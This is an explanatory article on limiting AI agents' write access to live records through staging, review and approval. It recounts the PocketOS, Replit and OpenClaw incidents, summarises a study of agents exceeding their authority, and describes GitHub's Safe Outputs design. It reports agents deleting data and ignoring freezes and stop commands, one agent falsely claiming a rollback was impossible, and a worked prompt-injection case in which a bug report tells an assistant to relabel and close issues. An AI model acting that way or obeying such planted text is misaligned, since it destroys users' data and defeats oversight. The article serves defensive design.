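# Restricting AI agents' write access to safety-relevant records through staged changes, review and approval

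## What it means to restrict what an AI agent can write

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Organisations use agents to edit files, update databases and deploy software. Some of the data an agent can reach consists of records that people and other systems act on without checking them again, such as the labels in a dataset or the status of an incident. The version they act on is the live record. Restricting an agent's write access means letting it propose a change to a live record but not make the change itself. A separate process makes the change after it has passed automatic checks and, in most designs, a person has approved it.

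### From the model's decision to the changed record

A language model produces text, which cannot change a database by itself. To make a change, the model needs a tool. A tool is an operation that a developer has described to the model, with a name and a list of arguments. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the steps in this process.

Suppose a company keeps a dataset of street photographs for training a pedestrian detector and uses an agent to find labelling mistakes. The developer has supplied a tool named `set_label`, which takes a photograph's number and a new label. The model examines photograph 20817, labelled "cyclist", and classifies it as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The model only outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and the two arguments. The application around it reads the request, calls the database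 and returns the result to the model as further input. The model then either requests another operation or finishes.

The database accepts the call because the application presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that establishes the caller's right to perform certain operations. The credential and the tool's own limits together determine the tool scope, meaning the operations and targets the agent can reach. Prompting the model to change only labels affects which requests it is likely to make but doesn't shrink the scope. If the agent also has a command line and a credential for the whole database, it can reach all of it.

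Developers can also build limits into the tool itself, so that it accepts only certain calls. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this tool fencing. A fenced `set_label` would accept only photographs from one dataset and labels from a fixed list, and would reject any other call before making any change.

Few organisations have a clear account of these permissions. Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *AgentRiskBOM* that an ordinary software inventory may show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can write to a code repository without approval. They inventoried the authority of 13 open-source agents and found that seven combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. They treat that combination as a reason to review a deployment first, not as a finding that it is unsafe.

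### Five kinds of live record

A dataset label is the answer attached to an example, such as "pedestrian" for a photograph. Engineers use labels to train and test models. A wrong label in the training data pushes a model towards the wrong answer, and one in the test data distorts the score people use to decide whether the model is good enough.

A registry is a catalogue from which people and programs fetch software packages or trained models. Each entry links a name and version to a file, and often records whether the file is fit for use. If an entry points to the wrong file, every machine that requests that name and version gets the wrong file.

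A deployment manifest is a file that lists the software versions and settings a set of servers should use. Deployment software reads the manifest and changes the servers to match, so one wrong line can release a faulty version to users with no further human decision.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its records hold the claims, the evidence and the links between them. Managers and regulators rely on the safety case when they decide whether the system may operate. They may permit an untested use if an agent files a test result under a claim that the test doesn't support.

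An incident record documents a failure from the first report to the repair. Its status shows engineers, managers and sometimes a regulator whether work remains. If an agent closes an incident whose cause persists, people stop looking for the cause and may not finish the repairs.

Software uses labels, registry entries and manifests with little human attention. Safety cases and incident statuses mostly go to people, who could in principle notice a mistake but who consult these records so that they don't have to repeat the investigation behind them.

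### Why a wrong write does more harm than a wrong answer

A wrong entry in a live record reaches everyone who uses the record and carries the record's authority, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually reaches one reader, who may doubt it. Errors can also spread silently between agents because each agent accepts the previous one's output as valid input, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents together. The framework cites an experiment by Barrak in which a chain of three agents planned, executed and criticised a task. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

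A stored error can also lead to a harmful action later. *StateWise* (2026) describes a coding agent whose stored notes wrongly list a protected branch of a code repository as unprotected. The agent relies on the note and force-pushes to the branch, which can overwrite the branch's history. A check on the command alone might block the push, but the false note would remain for the next task.

Undoing the damage is harder than correcting the entry. Somebody can change the label of photograph 20817 back in seconds, but that doesn't fix the detectors that engineers trained in the meantime, the scores they reported or the decisions that rested on those scores, and someone has to find them all. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) identifies this as an unsolved problem for information that passes between agents, because the work it reviews doesn't yet show how to list everything derived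 from a bad entry or how to roll back what agents have already produced from it. Some effects can't be reversed. Once a payment or message has gone out, later entries can only record it or compensate for it, as Salas (2026) observes in *Authority at Commit Time*.

The contrast has limits, because a wrong answer can be disastrous if a doctor or a pilot acts on it, and many writes are very easy to reverse. Safin and Balta therefore grade an agent's reach partly by how hard its actions are to undo. They put drafts, pending records and editable fields on one level, and final submissions, payments and updates to authoritative records on the level above. An agent may be able to change a private note and a registry entry with the same kind of tool call, but the two need very different permissions.

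### Three causes of a bad write

The simplest cause is an honest error, in which the agent attempts its assigned task, within its authority, and gets it wrong. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured such errors in documents from 52 professional fields. It gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks where the second should exactly undo the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merging them again. Any difference from the original document at the end counted as damage. After 20 edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Developers have since replaced those models with stronger ones, and the tasks involved reworking whole documents, so the figure doesn't show how often a current agent gets a single field wrong.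 More important for record-keeping, the errors were sparse but severe, which makes them easy to miss in a spot check, and they accumulated from one edit to the next.

An agent may also exceed its authority by taking a step that its credentials allow but its task or its owner's rules don't cover. For example, an agent with the goal of keeping a system running might switch off security updates because they require restarts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives this example in guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agent may carry out the unauthorised step competently, as an agent with a broad token did when it deleted the database of the company PocketOS.

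The third cause is prompt injection, in which outsiders plant instructions in material that the agent reads. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the contents of an email, web page or bug report as the same kind of input, and may follow a command in any of them. An attacker could add a sentence to a bug report telling any automated assistant to mark the incident as resolved. If the agent complies, the database receives a valid request from a trusted account. The audit log also looks normal, which delays discovery.

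Different causes of wrong writes call for different remedies. Better models and automatic checks reduce honest errors. A narrow tool scope limits what an agent can do beyond its authority, but doesn't prevent wrong writes within that scope. Filters catch only some planted instructions. Holding a change back from the live record helps even when the cause of an error is unknown. A wrong label in a staging area isn't used to train a detector, whether it came from a misreading or an attacker.

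### The path from candidate to live record

In the restricted version of the labelling system, the agent has a `propose_label` tool instead of `set_label`. The tool's credential can read the dataset and add files to a staging area, where proposed changes wait. For photograph 20817, the agent creates a candidate artifact, a small file that gives the photograph's number, its current label, the proposed label and a reason. The surrounding software adds the file's provenance, which lists the agent and model version that produced it, the inputs and the steps. Training jobs read only the live dataset, so the candidate does not affect them.

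The candidate then reaches a gate, which stops a change unless it meets stated conditions. Automatic checks confirm that the photograph exists, that "pedestrian" is a permitted label and that the current label is still "cyclist". A reviewer opens the photograph and sees the old and new labels side by side. *memorywire* (2026), a common format for changes to agents' stored memories, includes this kind of comparison so that the reviewer can judge the difference without having to search for it.

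If the reviewer agrees, the system records an approval, which is an authorised person's decision that this particular candidate may become live. The approval includes the candidate's digest, a short fingerprint that software computes from the file's contents and that changes if they change. If the agent edits the file after the review so that it covers 500 photographs, the new digest won't match the one in the approval, so the approval won't apply to the edited file.

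Promotion turns the candidate into the live record. The executor, a separate process that holds the credential for writing to the dataset, performs this step. It recomputes the digest, looks for a matching approval and checks the current label again, since the dataset may have changed during the wait. If a colleague has relabelled the photograph in the meantime, the executor rejects the change and the agent has to start again from the new state. Salas generalizes this rule with a central service that rejects any proposal whose governing policy, facts or software components have changed since the agent began work, even if the proposal still looks reasonable.

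These restrictions fail if the agent has another way to write to the records. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents make this more likely. In the past, when a person approved a code change on GitHub, that person's own login usually supplied the authority to merge it, so approving and merging went together. An agent's process may hold the merge credential while a person reviews the change on another screen, so it can merge without waiting for the review. The paper adds that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials.

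Salas tested this on a small scale, with separate processes on a local network. When the central service was the only route to the outside system, 18 authorised commands produced 18 effects. When he added a direct credential and used it to bypass the service, eight more effects occurred. Comparing the two sets of logs later revealed all eight but reversed none of them. Salas scripted the bypasses, so the test does not measure how often real agents would attempt one, but it shows that with a spare credential in place, the system could only detect bypasses afterwards, not prevent them.

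### Staging without approval, and approval without staging

Staging and approval are separate controls that often appear together, but a system can have either without the other. Staging means that a change has no effect yet, and approval means that a person has agreed to it.

PegasusAI Studio, a platform on which coding agents help scientists run computing workflows, relies on approval without staging. By default, according to *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project freely, but before it submits a workflow or writes elsewhere in the user's home directory, it shows the action and waits for a yes or no. A yes runs the action immediately, so there is no candidate change for a second person to inspect or for a test to run against. Such prompts also leave no approval record for a later process to check before the change becomes final, as Bindschaedler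 and colleagues note.

Staging without human review is common in automated software delivery, where a change waits in a staging area and the system promotes it if it passes the tests. Safin and Balta therefore treat staging as independent of human review. Staging makes a write reversible until promotion, since anyone can discard a bad draft without changing the record. But if promotion is automatic, staging protects the record only from errors the tests catch. For example, a test that checks whether "pedestrian" is a permitted label won't detect that the labeled photograph doesn't show a pedestrian.

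Designers can combine permissions with review by default. Under *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, an authorised write request becomes a draft for review unless an operator has switched on automatic execution for a limited time. A request without authorisation fails, so agents can't use the review queue to get around their permissions.

Approval is still a human judgement, and whoever influences the agent may influence the approver through it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which deals with agents that draft rules for sharing data between organisations, considers an honest approver who passes a harmful draft because it looks harmless. It proposes sending changes that might loosen a rule to two approvers and the rest to ordinary review. It concludes that such a process can make it harder to get a bad draft approved, and easier to detect when this happens,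 but can't make it impossible. How much protection an approver adds depends on the catch rate (the share of wrong or dangerous changes that a check stops), which has to be measured.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

The design rests on two principles that long predate AI agents. One is least privilege. Its classic statement, by Saltzer and Schroeder in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The labelling agent's job is to find mistakes and suggest corrections, which requires only reading the dataset and writing to the staging area. Under least privilege, it therefore shouldn't have write access to the dataset, however accurate it is.

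Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Businesses have long had one employee prepare a payment and another release it. Saltzer and Schroeder called the equivalent for computers separation of privilege, and credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys. Once the keys are held separately, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects. These correspond closely to the three causes of a bad write: honest errors, planted instructions and agents that exceed their authority.

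Review restricts an agent only while the power to propose changes is separate from the power to approve them. An agent that can approve its own proposed changes, or edit the list of approvers, has both powers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend that agents be unable to modify their own privileges, and that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

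## The PocketOS database deletion and the limits of instructions

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its written rules included a warning against destructive commands. The deletion went through because the agent found a credential that allowed it. In their published accounts, PocketOS's founder and its infrastructure provider, Railway, agree on the main events but not on whether PocketOS could have used a safer credential.

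### How the agent deleted the database

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reports that it was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try things out, not a staging area where changes wait for approval. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files.

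The agent found the token it needed for the deletion in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. The agent sent the token to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands, in a single request to delete the volume. Railway's server immediately deleted the volume, which held the production data. The whole episode took nine seconds.

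When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), which draws on an interview with Crane, reports that the volume had the same name in both. The model's explanation is plausible, but it's weak evidence because it is new text generated in reply to a question, not a log of what caused the deletion.

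Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane restored the service from the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect vehicles from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway later recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that, according to both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, the recovery took 30 minutes once Cooper had contacted Crane. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the backups had only looked unavailable to the customer, and that the company also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. Crane's post, which many later reports relied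 on, predates the recovery and describes the loss as lasting.

### The permission behind each step

| Step | Permission that made it possible | Limit that would have stopped or contained it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the token | It could read files unrelated to its task | Access to the task's own files only |
| A staging task reaches production | The token worked in every environment | A token valid only in staging |
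| The agent requests a deletion | The token allowed every operation | A token without the delete operation |
| The data disappears at once | The API ran deletions immediately | A delay during which the owner can cancel |
| The customer loses the backups | Deleting a volume also deleted its backups | Backups under a separate credential |

Crane and Railway disagree about the second and third rows. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so every token gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already choose a token for a single project and narrow it to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the entire account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

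Abdelwahab is right that a narrower token existed, but it might not have prevented the deletion. Crane wanted the token for managing domains, and if those domains served paying customers, the token had to work in production. A token restricted to production could still have deleted the production volume. Crane needed a token that could only add and remove domains. Of the access methods Abdelwahab lists, only one offers permissions for specific operations, and Railway built it for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

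Press reports conflicted on whose credential the agent used. Information Age described the access as provided by Railway, while the Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the developer had given the model access to production. The two first-hand accounts agree that the token belonged to PocketOS and that the agent found it on PocketOS's side without being given it. So no one at PocketOS decided to let the agent write to production. The agent could use every credential in every file it could open, and a list of the tools its owner had set up for it would have missed this token. Keeping write credentials in a separate process prevents an agent from obtaining them this way.

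The lack of a delay had already affected another customer. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway user posting as antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported using the same API call to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleting the wrong one, which held production data. A Railway employee answered that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, whereas the company's web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. A delay protects against careless people and agents, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. PocketOS noticed within minutes because its systems went down, but a wrong dataset label could easily go unnoticed for more than 48 hours.

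Railway also had a form of staging. Its dashboard collects changes to a project and shows the user the differences before anything takes effect, and Railway's own agent submits destructive operations for the same review. Cursor's agent called the API directly, which bypassed both the staging and the review. Salas found the same weakness in his test with a spare credential, but he had scripted the bypass, while Cursor's agent found one on its own.

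### A code freeze and an inbox

The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards concerned destructive git commands, which act on a code repository. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the instruction may not have covered it. That explanation doesn't apply to two other incidents, in which the user had explicitly told the agent not to act.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code from a conversation. He had declared a code freeze, which meant nobody was allowed to change the system, but during it the agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters, and Fortune (2025) adds that it had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The application was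 a demonstration, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* points out, but its data was real.

The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. At the time, Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, so an agent working on a draft could write to the live data. SaaStr says the platform offered no way to enforce a freeze. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself.

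Replit responded by changing what the agent can do. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. It can still change the development database's structure, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. The publishing process flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. But if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, publishing drops the column's data.

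The second incident involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In February 2026 she asked the agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent deleted more than 200 messages, according to TechBriefly (2026). Willison (2026) describes a screenshot that includes a command to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer and kill every process, as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* recounts.

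The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue believes the larger inbox triggered compaction. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the surrounding software compresses the earlier part to make room. Her rule was apparently lost in the compression. However, when Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied that it did and had violated it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The model may have produced that reply from her question alone, so it doesn't refute her explanation, which is still unconfirmed.

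The exact cause hardly matters for designing permissions. The agent needed only read access to suggest deletions. If its credential had allowed it only to read mail, the mail server would have rejected every attempt to move or delete messages, whether or not the rule was still in the model's input.

An instruction only influences which requests the model makes, and its effect can vary between runs. With an enforced permission, other software checks each request after the model makes it, and the wording of the prompt doesn't change the result. Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing." Yue's messages from her phone were more instructions, while killing the processes worked without the model's cooperation.

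Enforcement can fail too. Crane cites a bug in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves. An agent deleted files after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING." A Cursor team member acknowledged the bug in December 2025.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Incidents that people post about can't show how often agents exceed their authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this under test conditions in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, a study from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina. They collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and wrote a contract for each, containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. A run counts as a breach if the agent takes any action on the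 list, harmful or not. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent breaches its authority by posting a reply from the user's account that includes sensitive code, then completes the task by reporting the correct fix.

From the 44 cases, the researchers developed 286 tasks in ten fields, from travel to healthcare. Each task includes a pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction, a forbidden shortcut that saves work or a forged approval. The researchers left the forbidden action possible in the test environment, along with a legitimate way to finish. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused anything outside its authority. The researchers tested four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tools and runs it step by step, for 6,864 runs in total. Another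 model judged the results, and a human annotator who checked 100 of its verdicts on breaches agreed with 97.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. Among the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

| Model | Breaches at low effort | Breaches at high effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
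| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

These aren't rates for ordinary office work, because every task contained a known temptation. They could also be too low, since the judge counted only overstepping that was on the list. The runs were limited to 35 turns, so they provide little evidence about long sessions like Yue's. By design, the tasks also contained no text that revealed the boundary or warned against crossing it. The study therefore shows how well agents infer the limits of a request, not how often they break an explicit ban like Lemkin's.

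In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A company that only filters out prompt injection would miss most of this overstepping. Agents that behaved well in one run also didn't reliably do so in the next. When the researchers repeated 30 of the tasks three times, agents finished within their authority in 75.7% of individual runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of agent-task combinations.

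Agents that consulted the user before finishing had a breach rate of 14.0%, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, though Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and asked the user something, it asked only after the first breach. An approval prompt triggered by the surrounding software at least comes before the action.

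### Would better models make hard limits unnecessary?

A reasonable objection is that these failures are temporary. Developers have replaced the models behind the Replit and PocketOS deletions, and there are now stronger models than the four in the study. The choice of model clearly matters. With the same harness and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 10.5% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 26.6%. If the best models keep improving, the argument goes, owners will be able to rely on instructions alone and drop the permissions, which take work to maintain and sometimes block useful actions.

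The study gives this only partial support. More reasoning lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's breach rate by about three percentage points, raised Claude Sonnet 5's by about the same amount, and left the overall rate unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol breached its authority in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 18.9% in the third, so an owner could lose some of the benefit of a better model by changing the software around it. Zhang and colleagues also found no correlation between completing tasks and staying within authority, but nearly all the combinations completed more than 90% of tasks, which leaves little variation to compare. The study covered four models from four developers at one point in time, so it can't show whether the rate is falling.

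Even if the rate at which agents break instructions fell to one in 1,000 tasks, a company whose agents perform 1,000 tasks a day should still expect about one breach a day. The harm from each breach depends on what the agent can reach at the time. Organisations restrict what even competent employees can delete because people make mistakes too, as did the customer who reported deleting the wrong Railway volume on 13 April. A more careful model might well have checked which environment PocketOS's volume belonged to, but the file would still have contained a token with unrestricted permissions, which its owner believed could only manage domains.

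The limits would also have hindered the work less than the objection implies. Yue wanted suggestions, Lemkin was still building his app, and the PocketOS agent had a task in staging. None of these jobs required permission to delete live data. Better models strengthen the case for direct access mainly where the job is to change the record. In those cases, a credential that permits correct changes also permits wrong ones, so something has to examine each change.

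## How GitHub separates an agent's request from the write

GitHub hosts code repositories, most of which have a list of issues and a list of pull requests. Issues are bug reports and tasks that people open, label and eventually close, and pull requests propose changes to the code. Developers use the labels and statuses to decide what to work on, so an issue is a live record much like an incident record. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that runs agents on a repository, lets an agent sort issues without holding a credential that could change one. The agent files a request, and a later job with its own credential checks the request and carries it out. GitHub calls this arrangement Safe Outputs and sets out its rules in the *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October.

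### Two jobs with separate permissions

Workflows run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts jobs when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening an issue. The workflow's author describes the agent's task in a text file and lists the kinds of write the agent may request. A compiler turns the file into a series of jobs. One job runs the agent behind a firewall with a read-only token. A later job, the executor, runs fixed code with a write token.

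GitHub expresses the central requirement in set notation:

permissions(agent job) ∩ {issues:write, pull-requests:write, contents:write, …} = ∅

The symbol ∩ denotes the elements two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set, so the formula means that the agent's job must not have any permission that can change something on GitHub. This requirement applies throughout the agent's run, so the agent can't be given a write token even for a single step. The executor's credentials also mustn't reach the agent indirectly, through environment variables, files, logs or error messages.

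A program checks the rule by reading the permissions in the compiled workflow, so an author can find a violation before any agent runs. But this check covers only declared permissions, so it wouldn't find a token that someone had left in a project file, which is how the agent at PocketOS got its access. The firewall would help in that case, because an agent can't use a stray token to call an outside service without a network connection.

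Separate credentials are less useful if the agent can influence the process that holds them. To submit a code change, the software with the GitHub token has to find the right copy of the repository in a workspace that the agent can edit. An attacker who controls the agent could plant a folder that passes for another repository, or settings that make Git run the attacker's program inside the process that holds the token. GitHub added this threat to its list on 23 September 2026. The specification now restricts the search to a command that reads one setting and runs nothing from the repository. It also requires a check against the list of permitted repositories before any push.

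The specification is inconsistent about where that token is. In the threat description, the server that takes the agent's requests has the token, but in the main diagram the same server has no access to GitHub's API. Anyone who relies on the separation should check where the token is in their own installation.

### From the tool call to the write

To label an issue, the agent calls a tool named `add_labels`. A small server called the gateway checks the call against a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a request must or may have, and rejects it if a required field is missing or has the wrong type. The gateway also enforces some limits on content, such as a maximum of 10 mentions of other users in a comment, and its error message includes the limit so that the agent can correct the request.

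The gateway adds each valid request as a line in a file and replies "success", although nothing on GitHub has changed yet. *Safe Outputs*, GitHub's reference for workflow authors, explains that the identifier the agent receives confirms only that the system has recorded the request. If the agent then reports that it has labelled an issue, it may be wrong, because the executor can still reject the request.

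When the agent finishes, its job uploads the file to GitHub's artifact storage, and the executor's job downloads it from there. The file is a candidate artifact and the storage is its staging area. GitHub forbids passing requests through environment variables, network connections or shared folders, because these lack the storage's access control, audit log and way of detecting tampering. If someone cancels the run during the upload, the executor doesn't process the partial file.

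The executor repeats the schema check and then counts the requests. The author sets a maximum for each type of operation, and if the requests of one type exceed it, the executor rejects all of them. With a limit of three, four requests to create issues produce no issues. GitHub chose this rule to avoid leaving a half-finished set of changes, but it also lets one surplus request block three good ones. The limits apply to each run separately, so someone who files 50 hostile bug reports can start 50 runs, each with a full allowance.

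The executor then sanitises the agent's text by removing or disabling parts that could mislead readers or set off other software. It strips invisible characters and hidden comments, replaces links to websites outside the author's list, and disables mentions of people the workflow isn't allowed to notify. If a comment begins with "/close this issue", the executor puts a backslash in front so that another bot doesn't treat it as a command.

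The executor also decides which record the request may affect. By default, it accepts requests only for the workflow's own repository. Within the repository, the author chooses one of three target settings:

- With `triggering`, the default, the executor uses the issue that started the workflow and ignores any number the agent supplies.
- With a fixed number, it always uses that issue.
- With an asterisk, it uses the number the agent supplies.

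GitHub added this rule for labels to the specification only on 12 September 2026. The specification requires the executor itself to enforce the rule, regardless of any instructions in the agent's prompt or the tool's schema.

Finally, the executor calls GitHub's API to make the change. If one operation fails, the others can still go ahead, and the executor doesn't undo those that succeeded. New issues and comments normally carry a footer linking to the run that produced them and a hidden marker with the workflow's name. After a bad run, a maintainer can search for the marker to find the text the workflow posted. The search won't find labels the workflow added by mistake, because a label has no text to hold a marker.

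### A hostile bug report

Issue 412 describes a crash when a user exports a file. Below the description, its author has added a sentence telling any automated assistant to label issues 388 and 395 `duplicate`, label issue 401 `wontfix` and close issue 377, a genuine report of a security flaw. The agent follows the sentence and makes four calls. The workflow runs whenever someone opens an issue, and has this configuration:

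```yaml
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, duplicate, needs-info]
    max: 3
  close-issue:
    required-labels: [automated]
    max: 1
```

The agent may use three labels and make up to three labelling calls per run. It may request one closure, but only of an issue already labelled `automated`, and neither 377 nor 412 has that label. The configuration doesn't name a target, so the default applies. It states the labelling limit, which is sensible because the specification and the reference give different defaults, three calls and five respectively.

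All four calls fit their schemas, so the gateway records them. The executor counts three label requests and one closure, both within the limits, and sanitises the comment that accompanies the closure. It ignores the agent's issue numbers and directs every request to issue 412, which started the run. The first request adds `duplicate` to 412. The second changes nothing because 412 already has the label. The third fails because `wontfix` isn't on the list, and the closure fails because 412 isn't labelled `automated`.

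The table compares this result with the results of two other configurations. In one, the author sets both targets to an asterisk. In the other, the targets are unchanged but the limit is two labelling calls.

| Request | As configured | Agent chooses the issue | Two labelling calls at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 388 `duplicate` | Labels 412 instead | Labels 388 | Rejected, over the limit |
| Label 395 `duplicate` | No further change to 412 | Labels 395 | Rejected, over the limit |
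| Label 401 `wontfix` | Rejected, label not allowed | Rejected, label not allowed | Rejected, over the limit |
| Close 377 | Rejected, 412 isn't `automated` | Rejected, 377 isn't `automated` | Rejected, 412 isn't `automated` |

The original configuration protects all four issues the attacker named but mislabels a fifth, issue 412. This does little harm here because 412 is the attacker's own report. It would matter more in a workflow that also runs on new comments, because an attacker could comment on someone else's report and make it the triggering issue. Without the `required-labels` filter, the executor would then close that report.

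Rejecting a request with a mismatched number would be safer than ignoring the number, because the record would stay unchanged and the error would reveal the mismatch. The specification already has the executor reject a request to hide a comment if the comment belongs to a different issue from the one that started the run.

An author can add another job that checks the agent's output for signs of an attack. In this job's warning mode, the executor drops suspicious label changes and closures but still posts suspicious comments and new issues, with a prominent warning. A person with the `admin` or `maintain` role can later replay requests that the job blocked. The replay applies everything in the stored file as if the original run had succeeded, so that person needs to read the file first.

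### Previewing writes in staged mode

Authors can test a configuration in staged mode, where the executor validates requests and publishes a summary of what it would have done, but makes no changes. The summary includes the full text of each proposed issue or comment. An author can stage all types of request or only some, for example previewing pull requests while labels are applied as normal. With the hostile report, a preview would have shown the author that the executor was going to add the `duplicate` label to issue 412.

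Staged mode previews changes but, despite its name, doesn't queue them for approval. To go live, the author removes the setting, and later runs write without a preview. Each later run calls the model again on new input, so it may produce requests that the author never saw in testing. The preview helps the author find configuration mistakes and common agent errors, but it doesn't check each change to a live record.

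### Integrity levels for stored data

Agents can also save files for later runs in a store called cache memory. A triage agent might keep a list of known duplicates there. A hostile bug report could cause one run to save a false entry, and a more trusted run could act on it a week later, just as the coding agent in *StateWise* relied on a false note about a protected branch.

To prevent this, GitHub gives each run one of four integrity levels, which rank how far other runs may trust its data:

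| Level | Content it stands for |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Content that has passed review and joined the main code |
| `approved` | Pull requests that a reviewer has approved |
| `unapproved` | Open pull requests without approval |
| `none` | Workflows that set no policy on the content they accept |

Each level saves its files on a separate branch of the store. Before the agent starts, a setup step copies in the files from all the higher levels, keeping the higher level's version if two conflict. A run at `unapproved` can read what `merged` and `approved` runs have saved, but those runs never receive files from the `unapproved` run. The stored data's name includes the level and a digest of the workflow's policy, so if the policy changes, the system treats the old data as missing.

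GitHub describes a low-trust write that reaches a high-trust run as a violation of the Bell-LaPadula model. That model protects secrecy by stopping information from flowing to people who aren't cleared to see it. The rule that less trusted sources may not alter more trusted data comes from Kenneth Biba's integrity model, also from the 1970s.

The scheme has a weakness with older data. Stores from before the change don't record who wrote what, and GitHub expects the new naming system to exclude them. But if the setup step finds such files, it imports them at the `merged` level, which would give data of unknown origin the highest trust. GitHub also acknowledges that someone who has compromised the machine running the job could edit the branches directly.

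### Writes that no person approves

By default, Safe Outputs stages an agent's requested writes but does not require a person to approve them. According to GitHub, the executor may post text, change labels or merge pull requests automatically, depending on the configuration. Even a workflow with no configured outputs can create one issue per run.

Some of these outputs let an agent supply an approval itself, so authors should enable them with particular care. If an author enables pull request reviews without restricting their type, the agent can submit a review that approves the change. GitHub recommends allowing only comments. An experimental output lets an agent approve a workflow run that GitHub is holding for approval, though the executor first checks which workflow and pull requests are involved and refuses if they modify protected files.

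GitHub is stricter about merging. The executor merges a pull request only if it has passed the required tests and reviews and has no unresolved discussions. It never merges into the repository's default branch, which usually holds the main version of the code, or into any branch that the owner has protected.

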